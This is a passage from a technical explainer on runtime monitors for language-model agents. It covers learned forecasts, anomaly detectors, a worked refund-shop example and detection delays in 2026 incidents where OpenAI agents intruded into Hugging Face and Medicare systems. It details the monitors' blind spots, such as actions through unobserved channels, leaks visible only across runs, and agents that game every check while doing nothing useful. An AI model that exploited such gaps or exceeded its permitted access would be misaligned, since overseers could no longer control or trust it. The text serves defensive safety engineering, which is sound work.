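| Intervene when the chance of staying safe is below | Warning time, shortest to longest | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
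| 70% | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, has little practical value because it comes from a setting that also flagged every safe drive. At the setting with no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation.

The household tests used a GPT-4o-mini agent in a simulated home. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt, stating the rule, the current state and the estimated risk.

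| Response to an alarm | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At the 90% threshold, stopping the agent prevented about 38 unsafe runs in every 100 but also kept 49 tasks from being completed. Warning the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of the completed tasks, probably because a warned agent can fix the problem, for example by turning off a stove, and continue the task.

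In the household tests, ProbGuard takes about 430 milliseconds per decision to calculate the probabilities afresh. If it calculates them in advance, the time per decision falls to between 5 and 28 milliseconds for chains of up to 16 states. Each extra condition can double the number of states.

### What ProbGuard's guarantee covers

ProbGuard offers a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which means that if the developer records enough runs, the chain's estimate of the chance of staying safe will be within a chosen margin of the true value, with a chosen confidence. For a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the household chains need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The standard method would need an impractical number of runs for driving, so ProbGuard uses a weaker guarantee there that requires 185 to 1,016.

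The experiments used only 30 runs per task or driving scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the results above. The results are still evidence that the method can work.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent behaves like a Markov chain over the chosen states. If its behaviour depends on something the states leave out, such as the number of earlier requests, recording more runs won't correct the error. And a margin of 10 percentage points is wide for rare violations. For a normal refund ticket, the true chance of a violation is 0.4%, but an estimate of 10% would still be within the margin and would trigger an alarm on every ticket at the 10% threshold.

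### Points of no return

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) applied the same idea to data leaks. An agent might read a confidential file, summarize it and email the summary to an outsider, though no single step looks unsafe. Their chain has five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. The level depends on the most sensitive data the agent has opened, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. They recorded 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks.

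Dhodapkar and Pishori claim that every agent will eventually commit a violation without supervision. This follows from the design of their chain, in which "violated" is the only state that a run can't leave. If the shop removed "closed" from the refund chain and let every ticket continue forever, violations would become certain there too. They acknowledge that real agents finish their tasks and stop, so their monitor uses the chance of a violation within a limited number of steps.

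The paper defines a "point of no return" as a state from which the chance of a violation within five steps is above 85%. In research and communication tasks, this chance was 85.1% at the mild level and 96.9% at the elevated level. In system administration and debugging, it was below 5% at every level. The name is misleading, because a monitor could still block the email at that point.

All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, so even an agent at the safe level later went on to commit one. Some of these violations may not have been real, because the labelling software could detect that an agent had sent an email after opening sensitive data, but not whether the agent had removed the sensitive parts.

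On 72 test runs, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations and gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning. It raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language-model judge that assessed each step separately detected 52.6% of violations and had a 38.2% false-alarm rate. The judge took 588 milliseconds per step, while the monitor's table lookup took less than a thousandth of a millisecond.

The monitor is also given the type of task, which may explain nearly all of its advantage. Across all 357 runs, communication and data-handling tasks accounted for 180 of the 186 violations but only 20 of the 171 safe runs. A rule that flagged every task of these two types at the start would have caught 97% of violations, with false alarms on 12% of safe runs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that following the agent's risk level improves detection.

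### Forecasts without a fixed model

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposed a monitor that keeps learning while the agent works. It uses a Markov decision process, which extends a Markov chain by separating the agent's choice of action from the uncertain result. After each update, the monitor can recalculate figures such as the chance of success or the expected number of steps remaining. A high expected number of steps might indicate a loop.

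Koohestani built a working prototype of AgentGuard and connected it to RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs. The prototype shows that the design is feasible, but the paper reports no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so it doesn't show that the warnings are reliable. The paper also reports no measured overhead.

Another approach needs no past runs. At a 2025 workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, in *Auditing, Monitoring, and Intervention for Compliance of Advanced AI Systems*, proposed monitors that predict violations and intervene. In their full paper, *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), the monitor asks the agent's own model for several possible versions of its next three steps. It checks each version against the rules by formula progression, and the share with a violation is the forecast. If the forecast is too high, the monitor can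 do one of three things:

- generate five alternatives and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations;
- remind the agent of the part of the rule it still has to satisfy;
- take the next action from a copy of the model with instructions only to obey the rules.

Alamdari and colleagues tested this in three text-based simulations, with 40 runs for each method. For every combination of model and simulation, at least one intervention reduced the violation rate without significantly reducing task performance. But the best intervention varied, so an operator would have to test which one suits its agent.

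Sampling takes a lot of computation. If the refund agent's monitor generated ten versions of the next three steps, it would need 30 extra model calls before each action. The sampled versions also contain no new messages from the customer, so they can't show how the agent would react to an angry reply.

### Detectors that learn only from healthy runs

A new agent may have too few recorded violations to train a detector on. Some detectors therefore learn what healthy runs look like and treat anything unusual as a possible failure. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) builds one from echo-state networks, whose fixed random connections retain a fading memory of earlier steps. Only the output layer needs training, which takes less than two seconds.

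The network predicts a numerical description of the agent's next step, including its text, its choice of tool and the model's uncertainty. A large prediction error means the step is unusual. A CUSUM adds up these errors over the run. Dubey set the threshold to allow alarms on about 5% of healthy runs. The detector needs about 0.2 milliseconds per step, plus 0.7 milliseconds to prepare the description.

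On simulated step records, it caught 71% of failures an average of 4.6 steps ahead, with 4.4% false alarms. Dubey warns that the failure patterns were deliberately built into these records, so results on them don't predict performance in deployment. On real agent runs, the behavioural monitor caught 54% of failures with 17% false alarms. On a collection of runs from another project, with false alarms limited to 5%, it caught only 4.8% of failures, no better than random alarms. Most failures in that collection ended within three steps of their start, which left little time to gather evidence.

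Fixed checks did better on the same real runs. One check recalculated the agent's total from its tool results and caught 60% of failures. Adding a second check, that the agent had made every required tool call, raised this to 96%. Neither check raised a false alarm on 63 healthy runs. Both examine the finished work, so they don't give early warning, but they can catch a wrong answer before it reaches the customer.

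*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested a detector that, like Khan and Khan's probe, needs access to the model's internal values. It measures how far each step lies from the average step in successful runs, and scores a run by the step farthest from that average. On 660 customer-service runs, the detector's AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting the steps. The detector scored complete runs, so the result doesn't show how early it could have raised an alarm.

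In this test, 596 of the 660 runs failed. A shop should expect failures to be rare, and false alarms then outnumber real ones. Suppose 1% of 5,000 daily tickets fail, and a detector matches the rates in Dubey's simulation, catching 71% of failing tickets and wrongly flagging 4.4% of healthy ones. It would flag about 35 failing tickets and 218 healthy ones, so stopping the agent at every alarm would interrupt about six healthy tickets for each failing one. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such scores to decide which runs people should review first.

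### Measuring how early a warning comes

A monitor can have a high AUROC even if it detects failures only after they happen. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studied single replies in which a model starts to repeat itself and never stops. A rule that raises an alarm only when the reply reaches its maximum length had an almost perfect AUROC, even though the alarm came too late to prevent anything.

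Probes trained on the internal values of three open-weight models were allowed to raise alarms on 5% of healthy replies. For two models, the typical first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition began. For the third, Mistral, it came after the repetition had begun. On one model, probes on every layer had an AUROC above 0.96, but those on the best layer flagged seven times as many of the tokens just before the failure as those on the worst.

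De Negri and colleagues compare each monitor with random alarms at the same false-alarm rate, because some random alarms will also come before a failure. The driving and data-leak experiments didn't include this comparison, so they don't show how much of the warning time came from predicting failures and how much from a tendency to raise alarms early.

### When the agent changes

The refund automaton's guarantee still holds after the shop updates the agent, because the automaton adds up payments the same way whichever model requests them. But a forecast depends on the agent that produced the past runs. If the shop changes the model, instructions or tools, ProbGuard's PAC bound doesn't cover the new agent until the shop has recorded enough new runs and learned a new chain from them.

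In Dubey's test without this step, a detector calibrated on Qwen2.5 7B raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs when the agent used Llama 3.1 8B for the same kind of task. Its AUROC was 0.527, close to guessing, and rose to 0.885 after recalibration on runs of the new model.

An update can also make a monitor underestimate risk, which is harder to notice than a flood of false alarms. Suppose a new version of the refund agent pays $250 the first time a customer asks. No past run went straight from "normal" to "violation", so the monitor puts the risk at 0.4% until the money has gone. ProbGuard's extra count would give this move a small but inaccurate probability.

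Or suppose the update raises the chance that a near-limit ticket ends in a violation from 20% to 60%. The shop can detect this with a drift monitor on the outcomes of those tickets. With an average run length of 10,000 near-limit tickets, Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 24 tickets, or six hours at 100 such tickets a day. This works only if staff let enough of the tickets finish without intervening, or record whether each intervention was necessary.

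AgentGuard's continuous learning would help, but if it counts all runs equally, 100 runs of a new version will barely change figures based on 10,000 runs of the old one. Sampling from the current model avoids relying on old data but requires extra calls.

If the shop uses a learned chain, it should keep separate records for each version of the agent and test the chain's forecasts on new runs before relying on them. Only 2% of tickets reach the near-limit state, so 30 runs, the number in ProbGuard's experiments, would usually include none of them. The shop needs 5,000 runs to observe about 100 such tickets. That takes one day at 5,000 tickets a day but 50 days at 100 a day, and a provider may change the model again during those 50 days.

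## Which violations does each monitor miss, and what do they catch together?

A learned forecast becomes unreliable when the agent changes, which is also when new failures are most likely. The three basic monitors need no forecast, but they detect different failures and have different delays.

| | Per-action monitor | Progress monitor | Drift monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | each action and the history of the run | the run's events and a clock | recorded outcomes of many runs |
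| What an alarm proves | the action breaks the rule, if the records are accurate | the required event isn't on record by the deadline | the outcomes would be unlikely if nothing had changed |
| What silence proves | no recorded action has broken the rule so far | nothing on record was overdue at the last check | any change is probably small or recent |
| Detection latency | none if it checks requests, otherwise usually seconds | the rest of the deadline, plus up to one checking interval | hundreds to hundreds of thousands of runs |
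| Source of false alarms | wrong records, or a rule stricter than the shop intended | slow but healthy work | chance, a wrong baseline, or a change in the customers |
| Prevent or report | can block the action | can't stop time, but can hand the work to a person | reports only |

Only the drift monitor's delay depends on how busy the shop is. At 100 tickets a day instead of 5,000, a drift alarm takes 50 times as long, while the refund automaton still blocks an excessive payment at once and the progress monitor still reports an overdue ticket within five minutes of its deadline.

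The progress monitor raises most of the false alarms. With a 60-minute deadline, it flags about five healthy tickets a day as late, while a CUSUM with an average run length of 100,000 tickets raises a false alarm about once every 20 days.

A lack of alarms is evidence only if the monitor is working, because a monitor that has crashed or stopped receiving events after a software update raises no alarms either. The shop can check that its monitors work by staging violations. Once an hour, it could request a $250 refund on a test ticket where no real money can move, and alert staff if the automaton doesn't reject it. A test ticket that nobody works on should trigger the progress monitor after 60 to 65 minutes. To test the drift monitor, the shop can replay old records with extra refunds added. It has to keep all these tests out of the live refund rate.

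### Nine kinds of violation

Suppose the shop handles 5,000 tickets a day and uses the refund automaton, a 60-minute deadline with the faster stall and loop checks, and a CUSUM on the refund rate with a threshold of 300. The drift figures for rare acts come from Lorden's formula.

| Violation | Per-action monitor | Progress monitor | Drift monitor | Do all three miss it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forbidden action: a $250 refund without approval | blocks it | misses it | misses it | no |
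| Forbidden sequence: two $150 refunds on one ticket | blocks the second refund | misses it | misses it | no |
| Silent stall | misses it | 10 to 15 minutes | misses a single stall | no |
| Busy loop: the same lookup every 20 seconds | misses it | 1 minute with a repetition rule, 14 with a step cap | misses a single loop | no |
| Rare severe act: an address sent to a stranger | blocks it if a rule covers it | misses it | about 300,000 tickets to detect a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | no, if there is a rule |
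| Small rise in a harmful rate: refunds go from 5% to 7% | misses it | misses it | about 1,300 tickets | no |
| Leak visible only by comparing runs | misses it | misses it | misses it | **yes** |
| Action outside the observed channel: a refund from an unrecorded account | misses it | misses it | misses it | **yes** |
| Act the rule's author didn't foresee: a $300 voucher | misses it | misses it | misses it unless a measured rate changes | **yes, usually** |

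A second drift monitor could count stalls, but if the number of stuck tickets doubled from 10 a day to 20, Lorden's formula gives a delay of about 15,000 tickets, or three days, whereas the progress monitor finds each stuck ticket on the day it gets stuck. The count would still be useful because it can show that the stalls have a common cause.

The drift monitor takes about 60 days to report the rare severe act, and by then the agent would have sent about 60 addresses to strangers. A rule can block the first such message if the monitor enforcing it can recognise whose address it is.

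A rule that checks single payments can't replace the drift monitor for the refund rate unless somebody finds out which refunds are wrong and what they have in common.

### Gaps that all three share

Suppose the agent can read notes about one customer while it answers another. It might offer the second customer a smaller refund because of something in the first customer's notes. The refund is within the limit, the ticket closes on time and the overall rate may not change.

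Clarkson and Schneider's theory of hyperproperties includes requirements whose violations can be detected by comparing two finite runs, but not from either run alone. The shop can therefore test for a leak by running the same ticket twice in a test system and changing only the other customer's notes. If the agent always gave the same reply to the same input, any difference between the two replies would prove a leak.

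A language-model agent's replies may vary even when its input doesn't, so the shop has to compare many runs. To look for copied text, the shop can put an invented street name in the other customer's notes. One reply containing that name is enough to show copying, and if the agent copies it into 10% of its replies, 29 runs give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. To detect a subtler influence, such as a refund rate of 7% with one version of the notes and 5% with the other, the shop needs about 2,200 runs with each version.

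All three monitors miss a payment made outside the observed channel because they use the same incomplete record. Detecting it requires another source, such as the bank's statement, which the shop could compare with its own payment log every night. A $300 refund missing from the log would then show up within a day, which is too late to block the refund but soon enough to close the account.

An unforeseen act such as the voucher sometimes changes something the shop already measures. If the agent gave vouchers to customers who would otherwise have received refunds, the refund rate might fall from 5% to 3%. By Lorden's formula, a second CUSUM set to detect falls would take about 2,400 tickets, or 11 hours, to report the change. Staff would still have to find out why the rate fell.

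An agent can also satisfy all three of the shop's requirements and still be useless. It could give a $10 refund to a random 5% of customers, close those tickets, and hand the remaining tickets to a person. It would never exceed the refund limit, miss a deadline or change the refund rate. The shop could add a limit on handovers, but the agent might then close tickets without helping anyone.

These gaps explain why three monitors can give much less protection than their individual detection rates suggest. Two monitors that each miss 20% of violations will together miss 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same violations because both read the same incomplete log.

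Dantas and colleagues similarly conclude from their 38 studies that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They found no approach that is sound, complete and scalable, captures the intended meaning of its rules, and lets the agent finish its work.

### Detection delays in two incidents of 2026

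In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had done the same to a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The table shows how long people took to notice each intrusion.

| Activity | Began | Noticed | How | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
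| Agents exchanged messages through an internal OpenAI server | May 12 | around May 26 | an OpenAI team observed it | about 2 weeks |
| Agents took control of the server | June 26 | June 27 | alert from a security tool | 1 day |
| Agents used the public internet without permission | July 8 | July 19 to 20 | another security alert and the investigation that followed | 11 to 12 days |
| Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems | July 11 | by Hugging Face, in the week of July 13 | anomaly detection | about 2 to 5 days |
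| The same intrusion | July 11 | by OpenAI, July 20 | investigation of the July 19 alert | 9 days |
| An agent accessed the Medicare service | June 19, Australian time | by OpenAI, no later than August 12 | review of old runs | up to 54 days |
| The same access | June 19 | by the Australian agency, September 11 | email from OpenAI | 84 days |

The dates for OpenAI's own systems come from its August technical report. On June 27, a security tool quickly raised an alert, which responders traced to the test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on July 4, the agents used the server so heavily that it became unavailable, which triggered another alert the next day. Responders then found the unauthorised changes and took the server offline, nine days after the agents had gained control. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier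 response.

The July 5 alert resembles a progress monitor's alarm, because it reported that a service had stopped working. It didn't depend on a rule against what the agents were doing. If the agents had used the server less heavily, the alert might never have come.

The July 19 alert came on the same day as the activity that triggered it, but the agents had been using the internet without permission for 11 days. An operator that measures only the time from a suspicious event to its alert can therefore overlook a much longer delay since the violation began.

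Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system that collects security signals and uses a language model to separate real threats from ordinary noise. Several signals together revealed an intrusion in which the intruders spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The system doesn't fit neatly into the three kinds of monitor, though like a drift monitor it can detect a problem from events that prove little individually. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that part of the delay came after the signals were available.

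In the Medicare case, the public accounts mention no alarm at the time. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June. The company discovered this only when it reviewed old runs after the Hugging Face incident. That review worked like an offline monitor and could find the violation months later because the records still existed.

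Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the rest of the delay from documents presented to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review covering billions of runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, 29 days later. The email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for security tips from the public, and the agency took until September 15 to confirm the vulnerability. A faster monitor at OpenAI could have shortened the first 54 days, but the later delays came from people and procedures.

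The agency also didn't detect the access. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. A first report of an incident may also be incomplete. OpenAI's email said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the later statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (IT-Online, 2026) lists credentials among what the model retrieved.

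The two incidents fall under different gaps in the list of violations. OpenAI had meant to isolate the July test from the internet, so the forbidden act was clear and the problem was an unobserved or poorly controlled channel. The Medicare agent had to find published statistics, so a rule against visiting the government website would have blocked legitimate work. A useful rule would have had to distinguish permitted from forbidden uses of the site. A drift monitor would have been the wrong tool for either incident, because even a single intrusion is unacceptable.

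We can't tell from either incident how well monitors protect products in normal use. OpenAI (2026) said in its first announcement that it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off during the July test. The company later claimed that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but the incident can't confirm this. The table also includes only activity that someone eventually noticed. If other violations remain undiscovered, the true delays are longer than these cases suggest.

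OpenAI's report recommends several overlapping controls that don't depend on one another. For the refund agent, this means three monitors that separately read the payment log, the bank statement and customers' complaints are more useful together than three that all read the payment log.

### How the monitors affect one another

When a per-action monitor blocks a request, it can cause a later alarm from the progress monitor. Models in *The Verifier Tax* rarely recovered after a block, and the refund agent might stop too. If the automaton blocked 20 refunds a day and the agent stalled each time, the number of tickets missing the 60-minute deadline would rise from about 15 a day to about 35. Staff might suspect a slow database unless each ticket's alarm also showed that the per-action monitor had rejected a payment.

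Restarting a stuck agent can weaken the per-action monitor. If the shop treats the restart as a new run, the automaton may reset its refund total to $0. An agent that had already refunded $150 could then refund another $150 without an alarm. The shop therefore has to store the running total with the ticket and keep it through any restart.

A timeout can also lead the software to repeat an action that succeeded. Suppose the payment software waits 30 seconds for the bank and then tries again, but the bank needs 40 seconds and completes both payments. If the refund is $120, the automaton would block the second attempt, provided the software sends it through the monitor, because the total would be $240. If the refund is $80, the total is $160, which breaks no rule, so the customer receives the money twice. The refund rate doesn't change either, since a ticket with two refunds still counts once.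 The usual remedy is to give each refund a unique reference and have the bank ignore a second request with the same reference.

Interventions also change the data that a drift monitor tests. Suppose a faulty update makes the agent attempt refunds on 7% of tickets instead of 5%. On 1.5% of all tickets, it requests a single payment above $200, which the automaton blocks, and a person takes over without giving a refund. The recorded refund rate is only 5.5%, which delays the CUSUM's alarm from about six hours to more than three days. The shop can avoid this delay by counting all the refunds the agent requested, including the blocked ones.

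A change to a monitor can look like a change in the agent. If the shop shortens its deadline from 60 minutes to 20, the progress monitor hands over about 60 tickets a day instead of 15. By Lorden's formula, a drift monitor on these handovers would report a change after about 1,500 tickets, or seven hours. The handover rate would have risen, but staff would be wrong to take the alarm as evidence that the agent had changed. The shop needs a new baseline whenever it changes a rule, a deadline or the response to an alarm.

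Responding to a drift alarm can also trigger many reports from the progress monitor. If the shop pauses the agent, about 208 new tickets arrive every hour with nobody working on them. An hour later, the progress monitor starts to report about 17 overdue tickets at every five-minute check. The shop can avoid this by returning to the previous version of the agent, provided it has kept that version ready and the fault didn't exist before the update.

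### One faulty update, from release to alarm

Suppose the shop releases an update at 9:00 on a Monday, and it contains three faults:

- The agent gives small refunds for late deliveries, which the shop's policy doesn't allow. The share of tickets with a refund rises from 5% to 7%.
- The agent stops working on a ticket whenever the monitor rejects a refund.
- The agent gives some customers $50 vouchers through a new tool that sends no events to the monitors.

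The timeline follows one ticket about a broken kettle and then the refund rate over the whole day.

| Time | Event | Monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | the update goes live | no alarm |
| 9:04 | a customer opens the kettle ticket | the progress monitor starts its 60-minute clock |
| 9:08 | the agent requests a $150 refund | the automaton allows it and records a total of $150 |
| 9:12 | the agent requests another $150 | the automaton blocks it before the money moves |
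| 9:15 and 9:20 | the agent has done nothing since the block | the ticket has been inactive for 3 and then 8 minutes, so there is no alarm |
| 9:25 | the ticket has been inactive for 13 minutes | the progress monitor raises an alarm, stops the agent and hands the ticket to a person |
| about 15:15 | the agent has handled 1,300 tickets, about 91 of them with a refund instead of the usual 65 | the CUSUM raises an alarm |
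| Tuesday | the agent is still giving out vouchers unless staff have removed the update | no alarm about the vouchers |

Without the inactivity check, the alarm for the kettle ticket would have come at 10:05, one minute after the ticket's deadline and 53 minutes after the block. If the agent had repeated the rejected request every 20 seconds instead of stopping, a rule that reports three identical errors would have raised an alarm after 40 seconds.

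The drift alarm comes at 15:15 on average, after about 26 unauthorised refunds, though chance could make it come hours earlier or later. With the safer threshold of 100,000, the average time is about 22:30. Even at the lower threshold, a shop with 100 tickets a day would wait 13 days for the alarm.

Probe tasks could find the fault much sooner. If one test ticket concerns a late delivery and its chance of a refund jumps from 2% to 50%, as in the earlier example, about nine runs are enough, and the shop could finish them before the release. This works only if whoever wrote the tests thought of late deliveries.

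A gradual release helps only if the shop monitors the new version separately. Suppose the update handles 10% of tickets at first. The overall refund rate then rises to only 5.2%, which takes about 55 days to detect, according to Lorden's formula. If the shop runs the test on only the new version's 500 daily tickets, the delay is about six days.

When the CUSUM raises its alarm, refunds have probably become more common, but staff don't yet know why. A batch of faulty kettles could have the same effect. The timing suggests that the update is the cause, and reading the refunded tickets should reveal the late deliveries. The shop can then restore the old version and add a rule that the agent must record a reason for every refund and may not refund a late delivery. The per-action monitor should check that reason against the delivery records, so that it can block the first refund for a late delivery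 after a future update.

The vouchers need a separate check. If the shop compares its issued vouchers with the tickets every night, it can find them by Tuesday morning. Otherwise, it may learn about them when customers spend them.
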